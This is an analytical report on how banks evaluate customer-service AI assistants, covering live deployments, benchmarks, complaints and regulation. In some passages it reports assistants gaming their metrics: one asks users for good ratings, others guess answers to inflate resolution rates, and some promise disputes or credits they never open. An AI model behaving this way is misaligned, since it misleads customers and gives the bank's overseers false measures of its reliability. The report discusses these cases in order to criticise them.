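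A bank cannot assume that trained staff will close the gap either. The same summary describes a 2024 trial by Goh and others with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well alone. A trial that small could miss a modest benefit, but it is still a reason to test tools like Bank of America's assistant for service representatives with the representatives themselves.

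### How often bank staff get it wrong

An assistant that gives bad guidance in 20% of consultations needs to be compared with the alternative, which may be a member of staff who also makes mistakes. Mystery shopping is one way to measure how often staff give bad guidance. The FCA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) covers 231 visits that its predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, organised to six large firms in 2012. The shoppers asked how to invest £30,000 to £40,000. They recorded every meeting and answered questions about their real circumstances without a script, which makes them more realistic than most simulated customers.

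The assessors judged the advice unsuitable in 11% of visits. In another 15%, the adviser had not gathered enough information to ensure the advice was suitable. The combined rate was 26%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points, and it varied widely between firms. One adviser learned that a customer had about £9,000 of credit card debt and still recommended investing instead of paying it off. Another accepted a customer's answers about risk even after she had said "I haven't got a clue".

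Staff did worst when the shopper should not have invested. In about a tenth of the visits, the shopper needed the money back within three or four years, and staff gave unsuitable advice in most of those visits. The regulator suspected that sales incentives were part of the problem. A bank's AI assistant earns no commission, but as the fund experiment showed, the bank can create a similar bias through its instructions to the assistant.

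The 26% figure is not a fair baseline for a savings assistant in 2026. Giving investment advice is harder than answering a question about closing an account early, and British rules on advisers' pay and qualifications changed at the end of 2012, after the visits. The assessors also judged whole consultations, so their figure can't be compared with an exact-match score. The study by Takayanagi and colleagues is closer in method because it gave a human expert and the model the same task, but it involved only one expert and no bank.

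To get a usable baseline, a bank could send the same mystery shoppers with the same requests to its staff and its assistant, in random order, and have the same assessors mark both. It would need the full conversations, because in 17% of the 2012 visits the adviser's written report was misleading or left out the drawbacks of the recommendation. The regulator worried that firms checking only their files would miss the bad advice. An assistant's conversations are easier to check, if the bank keeps the transcripts and reads them.

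## Observation of assistants in use at banks

By October 2022, nearly 32 million customers had used Bank of America's chatbot, Erica, in more than a billion interactions, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Published evidence of how well such assistants serve people covers far fewer conversations, and the most detailed results from a working bank assistant cover 3,297 queries at one credit union.

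### FinRAG-12B at a US credit union

Katerenchuk and colleagues randomly sampled queries that customers of a large US credit union sent to its assistant between May and December 2025. An older model had answered 1,044 of the sampled queries, and FinRAG-12B had answered 2,253. Both models used the same search system and stored documents.

| | Older model | FinRAG-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries resolved | 77.4% | 84.5% |
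| Queries unresolved | 20.7% | 13.7% |
| Customers satisfied, overall | 59.5% | 62.9% |
| Customers satisfied, resolved queries | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Customers satisfied, unresolved queries | 23.7% | 25.9% |

The seven-point rise in resolution has a margin of error of about three points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in satisfaction could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 9.3. The width of that interval suggests that customers rated only about 1,200 of the queries, or just over a third.

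Customers evidently left ratings less often when their query went unresolved, so the overall satisfaction figures for both models are probably too high. The older model's 59.5% combines 65.0% satisfaction for resolved queries with 23.7% for unresolved ones, which implies that it had resolved about 87% of the rated queries, compared with 77.4% of all its queries. For FinRAG-12B, the corresponding shares are 91% and 84.5%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all queries gives overall satisfaction of about 56% for the older model and 61% for FinRAG-12B.

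Katerenchuk and colleagues conclude that satisfaction rose by 3.4 points because FinRAG-12B resolved more queries, not because customers liked its individual replies more. By their figures, the higher resolution rate explains only about half of the rise. The resolved share of rated queries rose by four points, and satisfaction was about 41 points higher for resolved queries than for unresolved ones, which accounts for 1.6 points. The other 1.8 points come from slightly higher satisfaction with both resolved and unresolved queries. The whole rise may be due to chance, so neither part is well established.

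A more serious problem is that the paper does not report how the credit union decided which model answered which query. Random sampling makes the queries representative of what each model received, but the two models may have received different kinds of queries. For example, if the older model served customers in the early months and FinRAG-12B in the later ones, the later customers may have asked easier questions.

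Suppose an assistant resolves 95% of simple questions, such as those about branch hours, but only 50% of questions about disputed payments. If simple questions grew from 60% to 77% of all questions, the overall resolution rate would rise from 77% to about 85% without any change in the assistant. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the improvement.

The live result also can't show whether offline scores predict live ones. The offline test compared FinRAG-12B with GPT-4.1 and Gemma, but the live test at the credit union compared it with an older production model, apparently one built on Mistral 7B. The paper gives no offline quality score for that older model. To find out, Backbase would have to run the older model on the 258 offline questions, or use GPT-4.1 to answer some of the credit union's customers.

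### What a resolution rate misses

The paper does not define "resolved", but it describes the improvement as more queries settled without a human agent. By that standard, a bank can record a conversation that closed early as resolved even though the customer did not get help.

| What the assistant does | What the customer does | Likely record | Good service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right figure, £10,050, and mentions the lost £150 | Decides to wait | Resolved | Yes |
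| Gives £10,200, the figure at the full rate | Closes the account and receives £10,050 | Resolved | No |
| Repeats a general page about savings | Gives up | Resolved | No |
| Cannot see the terms and brings in staff | Gets the right figure from a person | Unresolved | Yes |

A worse assistant can therefore have a higher resolution rate. Suppose one assistant answers 80 of 100 queries correctly and passes the other 20 to staff. Its resolution rate is 80%. A second assistant gives the same 80 correct answers but guesses at the other 20 and gets 10 of them wrong. If 8 of the 10 customers with wrong answers don't notice, its rate is 98%.

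Something similar could have happened at the credit union. If the older model declined more queries than FinRAG-12B did, FinRAG-12B's rate would be higher whether or not its extra answers were right. In the offline test, FinRAG-12B answered at least 16 questions that it should have declined.

Satisfaction ratings only partly make up for this. A third of the customers who rated a query that FinRAG-12B had resolved were not satisfied, which suggests that some of those queries were not really settled. But a customer who receives a wrong figure that looks right has no reason to give a low rating.

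For some queries, a bank has a better check in its own records. When the customer closes the account, a program can compare the recorded payout with the figure in the transcript. For other queries, staff could grade a random sample of the resolved conversations, and the bank could count how many customers came back about the same matter within a few weeks.

The kind of question affects the rate at least as much as the quality of the assistant. FF News' *AI Chatbots in Banking Apps Resolve Blocked Payments Just 11%* (2026) describes a study by the payments company DECTA, in which chatbots in European banking apps resolved only 11.4% of payment problems. Half of the users had to turn to a human agent. DECTA combined a survey of 1,506 consumers with 159,600 app store reviews, and people with a grievance may be more likely to write reviews, so the true rate could well be higher. But a blocked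 payment is much harder to resolve from stored documents than a question about opening hours, so the credit union's 84.5% is weak evidence of how its assistant would handle blocked payments.

In the US, JD Power's customer survey *AI-Powered Virtual Assistants Struggle with Complex Tasks in Bank and Credit Card* (2026) reports that satisfaction with assistants drops sharply for fraud, disputes and problem resolution. Only 28% of app customers used an assistant. Those who did were more satisfied overall, but the assistant may not be the reason, because people who already like their bank's app may be more willing to try its assistant.

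### Offline scores and randomised live tests for one system

ByteDance, the Chinese technology company behind TikTok, has published fuller results for OlaMind, a customer service system that answers questions about online accounts and livestreams rather than banking. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the system's offline scores, a check on the judges that gave them, and randomised tests with live users.

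The offline benchmark, OlaBench, has 5,000 items drawn from real customer service data. On 3,000 of them, a model judge rates dialogue quality, compliance with policy and use of tools from 1 to 5. The other 2,000 test for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and for business risks, such as promising more than the company can deliver. The overall score puts the three ratings and the two error rates on a common scale and averages them. For the final version of OlaMind, the calculation is:

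`(4.03/5 + 4.19/5 + 4.11/5 + (1 − 0.087) + (1 − 0.197)) ÷ 5 = 0.8364`

This gives a score of 83.64 out of 100, compared with 70.84 for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.58 for GPT-5.2.

On a sample of 200 items, the judge's ratings had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with those of human experts. Across 5,000 cases, the automatic risk check agreed with human labels 91.7% of the time. The hallucination check agreed 82.6% of the time, so about one in six of its verdicts was wrong by the human standard.

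In the live tests, Gao and colleagues split users at random between OlaMind and the model already in service. They compared the two models on the share of sessions that users marked as resolved and the share that went to a human agent. They ran these tests on both an early version of OlaMind and the final one.

| | Early version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Overall OlaBench score | 71.08 | 83.64 |
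| Hallucination rate on OlaBench | 43.9% | 19.7% |
| Community support: change in sessions resolved | +11.79% | +28.92% |
| Community support: change in sessions sent to staff | −2.55% | −6.08% |
| Livestreams: change in sessions resolved | +8.10% | +18.42% |
| Livestreams: change in sessions sent to staff | −1.88% | −7.12% |

Each of the four live tests covered between 5,000 and 17,600 sessions and gave a statistically significant result. Random assignment also removes the main doubt about the credit union's figures. The final version raised resolution for all 14 kinds of community support request, by between 3.88% and 69.19%.

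The size of the improvement is less clear, because the paper gives no resolution rate for the existing model and doesn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If the existing model resolved 40% of sessions, a change of +28.92% could mean a new rate of about 52% or about 69%.

The version with the higher OlaBench score also did better with live users, as it should if the benchmark predicts real-world performance. But this is weak evidence, because only two versions have both kinds of result. The paper gives no OlaBench score for the existing model, and Gao and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro on live users. If the scores had no predictive value, the two rankings would still match half the time with two versions, but only once in 120 with five models. Testing the same two versions in a second setting adds little, since whatever made the final version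 better in one setting probably helped it in the other.

The two versions also come from a single line of training, in which all five measures improved together. Almost any sensible test would therefore have ranked the final version higher, and the live results can't show which measures mattered to users. Banks usually have to choose between unrelated models with different strengths, which is harder, and these results don't show that OlaBench would rank such models correctly.

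Another reason to distrust OlaMind's lead over GPT-5.2 is that Gao and colleagues rewarded OlaMind during training for the same qualities that OlaBench measures. They also built the leading version from the same model that judged dialogue quality, policy compliance and tool use. GPT-5.2 had neither advantage. The live tests are better evidence that the training worked, because the users who marked sessions as resolved had no part in the training.

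Users' own marks are also an imperfect measure of reliability. The early version hallucinated on 43.9% of the relevant OlaBench items, compared with 23.7% for the model it was built from, yet users marked more of its sessions as resolved than they did for the existing model. The existing model's hallucination rate is unknown and may have been even higher. But the early version had learned a warmer, more reassuring style from human agents, which users can judge more easily than they can spot an invented rule. A model can also raise its marks by asking for good ones. One sample reply in the paper, from a model that supplied reference answers, ends by asking for a good rating. The marking scheme gives credit for leaving such requests out.

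Error rates on OlaBench were also much higher than in actual use. Staff who checked live conversations each day found business risks in fewer than 0.05% of them and hallucinations in fewer than 10%, compared with 8.7% and 19.7% on the benchmark. This is probably mainly because Gao and colleagues built those parts of OlaBench from past conversations with potential safety problems. Concentrating on hard cases helps to separate good models from bad ones, but it means the benchmark's error rates do not estimate how often customers will encounter errors.

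### What banks' chatbots can do for customers

A chatbot may understand a request to close an account but be unable to act on it. Turner's *New Benchmark Finds Banking Chatbots Falling Short* describes a 2026 review of 20 providers by the company BehindLogin, which observed verified customers using chatbots inside their own banking apps.

| What the chatbot could do | Providers out of 20 |
|---|---|
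| Reliably interpret requests in ordinary language | 7 |
| Make meaningful use of the customer's data | 9 |
| Complete tasks on the customer's account | 6 |

Revolut came first overall, and Starling Bank won the award for taking action. Most of the other chatbots sent customers back to the menus or help pages they were trying to avoid.

Watching customers in their own apps avoids some of the problems with simulated customers. However, Turner does not give the number of customers or conversations, list the tasks or define "reliably". These details matter less for the count of six providers whose chatbots could complete tasks, because a single success shows that a chatbot can complete a task. Other chatbots may be able to complete tasks that no customer tried, so six is best read as a minimum.

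Judging reliability takes many more observations. If BehindLogin watched only a few conversations per provider, two equally good chatbots could easily have received different verdicts.

Turner also does not separate chatbots that run on language models from older ones that match keywords, so the review is weak evidence of what current models can do. It is better evidence about chatbots' access to customer data. Eleven of the 20 chatbots made no meaningful use of this data, which is needed to answer the early-closure question. A bank with such a chatbot would gain more from connecting it to customer records than from buying a model with a higher benchmark score.

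### Which provider public assistants recommend

People choosing a bank can ask a public assistant for recommendations. In *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks*, Crosman (September 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended Mercury far more often than licensed institutions in conversations about small-business banking. Mercury is a financial technology company, not a bank. Its Apple App Store listing, *Bank Differently*, names Choice Financial Group and Column as the banks that provide its banking services. Its deposit insurance also comes through partner banks.

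Counting recommendations shows whether the assistants favour a company, but not whether they gave good advice. Mercury may suit many small businesses, and no answer key lists the right provider for each one. A good reply would ask what the business needs, such as a loan or a place to deposit cash, and explain who holds and insures the money.

The leading bank in the models' answers also changes with the questions. Two months earlier, Crosman (2026), in *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete*, described a study of consumer-banking questions in which JPMorgan, the largest US bank, had nearly a third of the models' "mindshare". Backbase's *The Compressed Market* (2026) analysed 6,881 answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to general questions about retail banking and found that five brands received 70% of the recommendations. A finding about small businesses therefore can't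 be extended to someone looking for a savings account.

Recommendations can also change within a conversation. American Banker's *Do you know what Gen AI is saying about your bank?* reports that testers for AIVO Journal found that assistants' answers about banks changed after further prompts. *AIVO Surface™* (2026), an index of 15 global banks, records which banks assistants still recommend at the end of 320 four-turn conversations. This is closer to how someone chooses a bank than a count of first replies, but it measures only whether a recommendation lasts, not whether it is good.

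### Complaints and a reversal

Complaints can reveal failures that a resolution rate misses. The CFPB quotes a customer who asked for help in a bank's chat and was told that a dispute would be opened and a temporary credit would follow within 48 hours. Days later, neither had happened. In a second chat, the customer was told that nobody had opened the dispute and was given the same promise, which again was not kept. The bank could have counted either chat as resolved when it ended. The customer referred to "agents", so people may have made the mistakes, but an assistant that promises an action without carrying it out would leave the same record.

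Another customer had a credit card payment due that day, made no progress after repeated exchanges with a virtual assistant, and expected a late fee as a result. A third had received a debt collector's notice from a company where they had no account, and the chat kept prompting them to log in.

These complaints are evidence that such failures happen, but they don't show how often. The CFPB does not report what share of chatbot conversations led to a complaint, and an estimated 98 million people used a bank's chatbot in the US in 2022. Complaints leave out customers who were served well and those who never discovered that an answer was wrong. The complaints are also old, and when the CFPB published its report, much of the industry still used simple chatbots that followed fixed rules. A current language model would probably understand that someone without an account can't log in, but it could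 still promise to open a dispute when it has no tool to do so.

Such loops will become easier to get out of in California from January 1, 2027, when businesses must try to connect customers using a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). If a bank made staff easier to reach in this way, its assistant's resolution rate could fall even though the assistant's answers were no worse.

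Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the Finance Sector Union, which represents its workers, disagreed about another live measure, the number of calls that reach staff. In July 2025, the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It said calls had fallen by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

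The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank reversed the cuts. The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide the 45 jobs were no longer needed (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). It also apologised to the staff and let them choose whether to stay.

The union had an interest in the outcome, but both accounts of the calls could be true. If demand grew by 5,000 calls a week for other reasons and the bot handled 2,000 of them, staff would still get 3,000 more calls a week than before. The reversal proves that the bank misjudged how many staff it needed, but not that the bot gave wrong answers, and none of these accounts includes an error rate. To measure the bot's contribution, the bank could have sent some callers at random straight to staff and the rest to the bot, then compared the staff time each group needed over the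 following weeks, including repeat calls.

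## What reviewers and regulators say a benchmark score can support

Before a bank releases an assistant to customers, it has no live results and must decide how much to conclude from test scores. Benchmark researchers, people who choose or validate models for banks, and financial regulators have published views on this and largely agree that a score can help a bank choose which models to test further but can't show that an assistant is ready for customers.

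### The review of 445 benchmarks

For their November 2025 review, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not fit, leaving 522. Experts, 29 in all, read those and kept 445.

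The experts answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, such as how it defined the ability being tested, where the test items came from and what evidence it gave that the test was valid. These answers involve judgment, and when a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, the average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to two experts giving the same answer 76% of the time.

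| Part of the benchmark | What the experts found |
|---|---|
| Definition | 21.8% did not define the ability they tested, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested |
| Tasks | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only invented ones |
| Choice of items | 12.3% used only data that was easy to get |
| Comparison with people | 67.6% had no human scores for comparison |
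| Validity | 46.6% gave no evidence that the test measured what it claimed to measure |

Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. The percentages don't describe financial benchmarks specifically, because the review left out specialised conferences and tests that companies publish themselves. BankMathBench and the Finance Agent benchmark both appeared after the period the review covers. The checklist that Bean and colleagues drew up from these faults is more useful to a bank, since anyone can apply it to a new benchmark.

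### The checklist applied to BankMathBench

Lee and colleagues present BankMathBench, a set of calculation questions about deposits, savings and loans, as a test of numerical reasoning in banking scenarios. They do not claim that a high score shows a model is ready for customer consultations. A supplier might make that claim to a bank, however, and a buyer could easily read too much into a score of 92.7%. The checklist has eight recommendations.

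| Recommendation | What BankMathBench offers | Does it support the supplier's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Calculation at three levels of difficulty | No, a consultation also requires finding out facts and explaining the result |
| Measure only that ability | Scores without a calculator mix understanding with long multiplication | Partly, if the model had a calculator |
| Use representative items | GPT-4o wrote complete questions, and two bankers checked them | No, many customers leave out details |
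| State the limits of reused data | The questions are new | Yes, reuse is not a problem here |
| Prepare for contamination | The questions are unpublished | Yes, until their release |
| Use statistics | The number of questions, but no margins of error | Only for large differences between models |
| Analyse errors | The size of one model's errors, and some examples | Only for errors in calculation |
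| Justify validity | The bankers asked whether each question could come up in a consultation | Only slightly, because nobody compared scores with real consultations |

The claim fails mainly on definition and choice of items, which are the hardest faults to fix. Calculating a margin of error takes minutes, and giving every model a calculator is not much harder. But assessing consultations would require a different kind of test, such as a simulated conversation.

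Contamination could become a problem later, because Lee and colleagues plan to publish the dataset after an internal review and do not mention holding any questions back.

Bean and colleagues reached a similar verdict when they applied the checklist to GSM8K, the set of school word problems. They judged it generally valid for school mathematics but wanted more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. They also suggested that models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, a change that would suit BankMathBench too.

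The checklist's eight recommendations include justifying a test's relevance to real applications, but not comparing its scores with results in actual use. A benchmark could therefore meet all eight and still be a poor predictor of how an assistant will perform.

### 452 benchmarks combined into banking scores

Combining benchmarks is one response to the limits of any single test. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) does this with 452 public benchmarks and 288 models. Hudson works at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but the rankings use only public data and don't describe the bank's own systems or choices.

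Hudson assigned each benchmark to one or more of 41 work activities, such as "Getting Information", from a US government list. Hudson then linked these activities to 38 areas of banking, such as payments or customer management, from an industry standard. A model's score for an area is the average of its ratings on the linked activities.

The ratings come from a method used to rank chess players. Each benchmark becomes a series of matches in which the model with the higher score wins. All models start with the same rating, and each match moves the winner up and the loser down. The size of the move depends on the benchmark's weight:

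`weight = discrimination × coverage × recency`

Discrimination measures how widely the ten best recent models are spread on the benchmark. Coverage is the share of models from the past 12 months that have a score on it, and recency reflects how new those models are. Hudson scales each factor so that the best benchmark gets 1. The multiplication means that a low value on any factor pulls the whole weight down, as in Hudson's example of a benchmark that separates the top models well but has few and mostly older results:

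`0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054`

If this were a test of deposit terms, and a general reasoning test had values of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the reasoning test's weight would be 0.405. That is 7.5 times the deposit test's weight, even though the reasoning test separates the best models less well and has nothing to do with deposits. In a match between two equally rated models, the winner would gain about 0.9 rating points on the deposit test and 6.5 on the reasoning test.

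Hudson considers relevance when assigning benchmarks to activities, but the formula then weights banking and general tests by the same three factors, none of which is relevance. Hudson acknowledges that a test highly relevant to finance can get a low weight because few developers report results on it.

There is a reasonable case for the coverage factor, since a test can't rank models that haven't taken it, but the factor discounts rarely reported tests a second time. A model without a score plays no matches on a test, so a rarely reported test already has fewer chances to move the ratings. The coverage factor then makes each of those matches count for less.

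Hudson's June 2026 rankings give zero weight to any benchmark with scores for fewer than three recent models. Nearly all the models that Lee and colleagues tested on BankMathBench came out before June 2025, so the benchmark would have had no weight even if Hudson's source of scores had listed it.

### Which tests sit behind a banking score

Changing the weights would not solve the problem. When Hudson gave every benchmark the same weight, the new rankings correlated with the original ones at about 0.91, averaged over four areas of banking. The larger problem is that few public tests cover what bank staff do, and only 24 of the 41 activities have any benchmark. Those without one include resolving conflicts and negotiating, which would matter in a dispute over a payment.

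"Loans and Deposits" is the area closest to a question about closing a savings account early. Its score comes from two activities: judging the qualities of things or people, and checking information against standards. Hudson assigns MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to the first activity and tests of factual recall to the second. A model could therefore rank first in this area without having calculated the interest on a deposit.

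Another activity, "Assisting and Caring for Others", contributes to the scores for customer servicing. Nine of its 21 benchmarks are versions of MMLU, two are about health and one is a translation test. None of the 21 is about a bank's customers, though they may identify generally capable models, which may well be better at helping customers.

A model also gets the same credit for winning a match by 0.1 points as for winning by 20, although a gap of 0.1 is usually just chance. Some of this noise should cancel out over hundreds of matches. It is a bigger risk in areas with few tests, which are often the specialised ones that a bank cares about.

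Hudson ran several checks on the method, including how much the rankings change under different weights and how many models have enough results in each area. None compared the rankings with how well models did a bank's own work, so the checks don't show whether the top model in "Loans and Deposits" handles deposit work better than the one ranked tenth.

### The case for screening with public scores

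Hudson argues for public benchmarks mainly on practical grounds. Models come out faster than a bank can test them, and running even a modest set of tests on hundreds of models is expensive. Before a bank can send its own data to a model, it also has to assess the supplier, check security and agree how the supplier will handle the data. If these steps took only two working days per model, 288 models would take 576 working days.

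A bank's own tests need upkeep too. Someone with banking knowledge has to write questions that distinguish between good models, then revise them when products or rules change. A bank that uses public scores avoids most of this work and can trace each ranking to the underlying results.

Hudson relied on other people's results and did not verify them. Many of the scores come from the companies that developed the models. Developers are more likely to publish favorable results, so a missing score may be a bad sign, but the method treats it as neutral.

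### The case for testing the whole system

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (July 2026) argues that a bank should never approve an assistant on benchmark scores alone. Its authors work at Prometeia, which has validated such systems for financial institutions, so they have a commercial interest in more validation. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A benchmark usually tests a model, whereas customers use a system that also includes stored documents, a search function, software tools, safety controls and staff who take over difficult cases.

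The authors divide validation into five areas. For an assistant that answers questions about closing an account early, a bank might ask:

| Area | Question about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Data | Are the stored terms complete and up to date? |
| Model design | Can the assistant look up the account and use a calculator? |
| Performance | How often is the payout right, and how bad are the worst errors? |
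| Use and governance | When does a member of staff take over, and who is responsible for mistakes? |
| IT | What happens if the supplier's model is slow or unavailable? |

Validation produces a package of evidence that leads to approval, conditional approval or rejection. A BankMathBench score supplies a small part of that evidence.

The paper also recommends checking the assistant's steps as well as its final answer. Suppose a customer has two savings accounts with the same balance and terms, and the assistant looks up the wrong one and quotes £10,050. A test of the final answer would pass it because the figure happens to be right. A record of the steps would show the wrong account number, so the mistake could be caught before it led the assistant to close the wrong account.

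Rerunning a failed conversation can help find the cause. If the assistant gives the wrong payout, the bank can supply the correct terms and try again. If the second answer is correct, the search function was probably at fault. If it is still wrong, the fault is more likely in the model or its instructions.

This position paper reports no measurements, including any of whether banks that follow its advice have fewer failures or of what the work costs. A bank therefore can't tell from it how much validation is enough for a low-risk assistant.

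### Where the two sides agree

The strongest point in Hudson's favour is that a bank can't validate a complete system for every model on the market. It has to narrow the choice, and a traceable ranking is a better way to do that than relying on a supplier's advertising or a manager's habit.

A poor ranking can also remove the best model before the bank runs its own tests. The FinRiskAtlas results showed how much a firm can lose by choosing a model on its general knowledge score. Hudson's rankings by area should reduce this risk, but only where relevant tests exist. Hudson accepts that the scores are a weak guide in areas such as compliance, where public tests are scarce and a bank's own evaluation matters most.

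Both papers accept benchmarks for initial screening, but not as a replacement for other checks. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* also accepts them for comparing models. Hudson lists the checks that a score for an area of banking does not replace, including tests on the bank's own tasks, privacy and security reviews, and legal review.

When screening models, a bank should use public scores only to remove clearly weak ones and keep the shortlist fairly long, so that it doesn't miss a good model. Once it has results from its own tasks, it has little reason to return to the public ranking.

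The two papers differ more on replacing a model already in use. Hudson suggests using rating gaps to choose a substitute in case a supplier has an outage, so that a model two points behind would be preferable to one ten points behind. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* warns that a model with better scores may still refuse different requests, cite sources differently or use tools less reliably. Hudson agrees that any substitute needs its own review. A bank would have to do that review in advance, because it would not have time during an outage.

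### A pass mark for regulated work

An average score can hide a serious fault. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (Ahuja, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. Ahuja, who works in investment banking, wanted to measure whether a banker could defend a model's output to a client or a regulator.

Each output gets seven scores from 0 to 5, for factual accuracy, links to evidence, consistent numbers, completeness, absence of unsupported additions, usefulness for a decision, and how easily a person can check the work. For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja recommends an average of at least 4.0 with no score below 3.

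In one of the five tasks, the models wrote a one-page profile of a company from its public reports.

| Model | Average | Lowest score | Meets the recommended standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.48 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.05 | 2.67 (usefulness) | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.00 | 2.67 (usefulness) | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.33 | 1.00 (usefulness) | No |

Opus 4.7 would have passed on its average alone, because perfect scores of 5.00 for avoiding unsupported additions and for ease of checking offset its low score on usefulness. It failed because that low score fell below the minimum required for each score. A reply to the early-closure customer that gave only "£10,050" would also fail on a minimum. It would get full marks under exact match, but 0 for evidence on Ahuja's scale because it cites no terms.

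The results are less convincing than the rule. The task was designed around five companies, but the published averages are all multiples of one third, which suggests each model's result comes from only three profiles. One additional useful profile could have changed whether Opus passed. Ahuja also cut every document to 6,000 tokens, so the models never had to find a clause deep in a long document, as a bank's assistant often must.

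Whether work passes also depends on which model marks it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave all the scores in the table and was also one of the models tested. Ahuja had three other models mark the same work, and GPT-5.5 scored it about 0.7 points lower than Sonnet on average. Work that averaged 4.5 with Sonnet could therefore get 3.8 from GPT-5.5 and fail. Ahuja advises using the scores only to compare models marked by the same judge, but that advice is hard to reconcile with a fixed pass mark of 4.0.

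No bankers marked the outputs. Ahuja sensibly suggests fixing this by recording when a bank's reviewers accept or reject a model's work, then calculating which of the seven scores predict their decisions. The bank could use the results to set its pass mark and to check whether usefulness deserves the importance Ahuja gives it.

### What US regulators ask for

The main US guidance on validating models does not cover the models behind modern assistants. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other federal banking agencies, describes three kinds of evidence:

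- **Conceptual soundness:** whether the design, assumptions and data suit the purpose.
- **Outcomes analysis:** how the model's outputs compare with what happened in the real world.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, and the same principles apply to models bought from a supplier. A benchmark score could help justify a model's design, but it can't replace outcomes analysis, such as checking quoted payouts against the amounts the bank paid.

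However, a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. Both parts of an early-closure assistant that combines a language model with an interest calculator would therefore fall outside the guidance. The agencies still expect banks to use their general risk management to determine what controls such a system needs.

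The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the other two agencies. Its notice of the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans to ask the industry for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

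*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June supervisors had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, without waiting for new guidance. In September, an umbrella group for state regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these materials could reach many small banks that the federal guidance largely leaves out.

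Later that month, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that a group of attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had left AI agents out of their guidance.

The OCC has since partly filled the gap with a framework to guide examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI, including agents and customer service. It has sections on testing, performance monitoring, human control, suppliers and documentation, and extends model risk management to these systems. Its controls and risk tiers are illustrative, but a national bank would be wise to prepare the evidence its examiners may ask for.

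### Rules in the UK, Singapore and the EU

In the UK, the FCA relies mostly on rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses. Its Consumer Duty, binding since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, test their communications where appropriate and monitor the results. A bank that replaced a web page with a chatbot would therefore need to know whether customers still understood their options, which no benchmark score can establish.

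The FCA also set up a voluntary scheme called AI Live Testing in 2025. Firms with a system close to release can work with the regulator on how to test it and then try it under real conditions.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Firms would be expected to keep a list of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. The regulator's guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's view of the firm's risks.

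The EU's AI Act is binding, and its requirements depend on what a system does. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* points out that an internal assistant and a system that helps assess creditworthiness may be subject to different requirements even if they use the same model. The Act treats assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings requirements for risk management, testing, records and human oversight. An assistant that only explains savings terms would normally be subject to much lighter requirements, mainly to make clear that the customer is dealing with AI.

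The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and to August 2028 for the rest.

| Rules or guidance | Main evidence | Binding? | Covers generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' guidance, April 2026 | Sound design, comparison with real outcomes, monitoring | No | No |
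| OCC framework for examiners | Testing, monitoring, human control, documentation | A guide for examiners | Yes |
| FCA's Consumer Duty | Testing of communications, monitoring of customer outcomes | Yes | Yes, like any other technology |
| FCA's AI Live Testing | Results from a trial under real conditions | Voluntary | Yes |
| Singapore's proposed guidelines | Assessment of possible harm, testing, monitoring | No | Yes |
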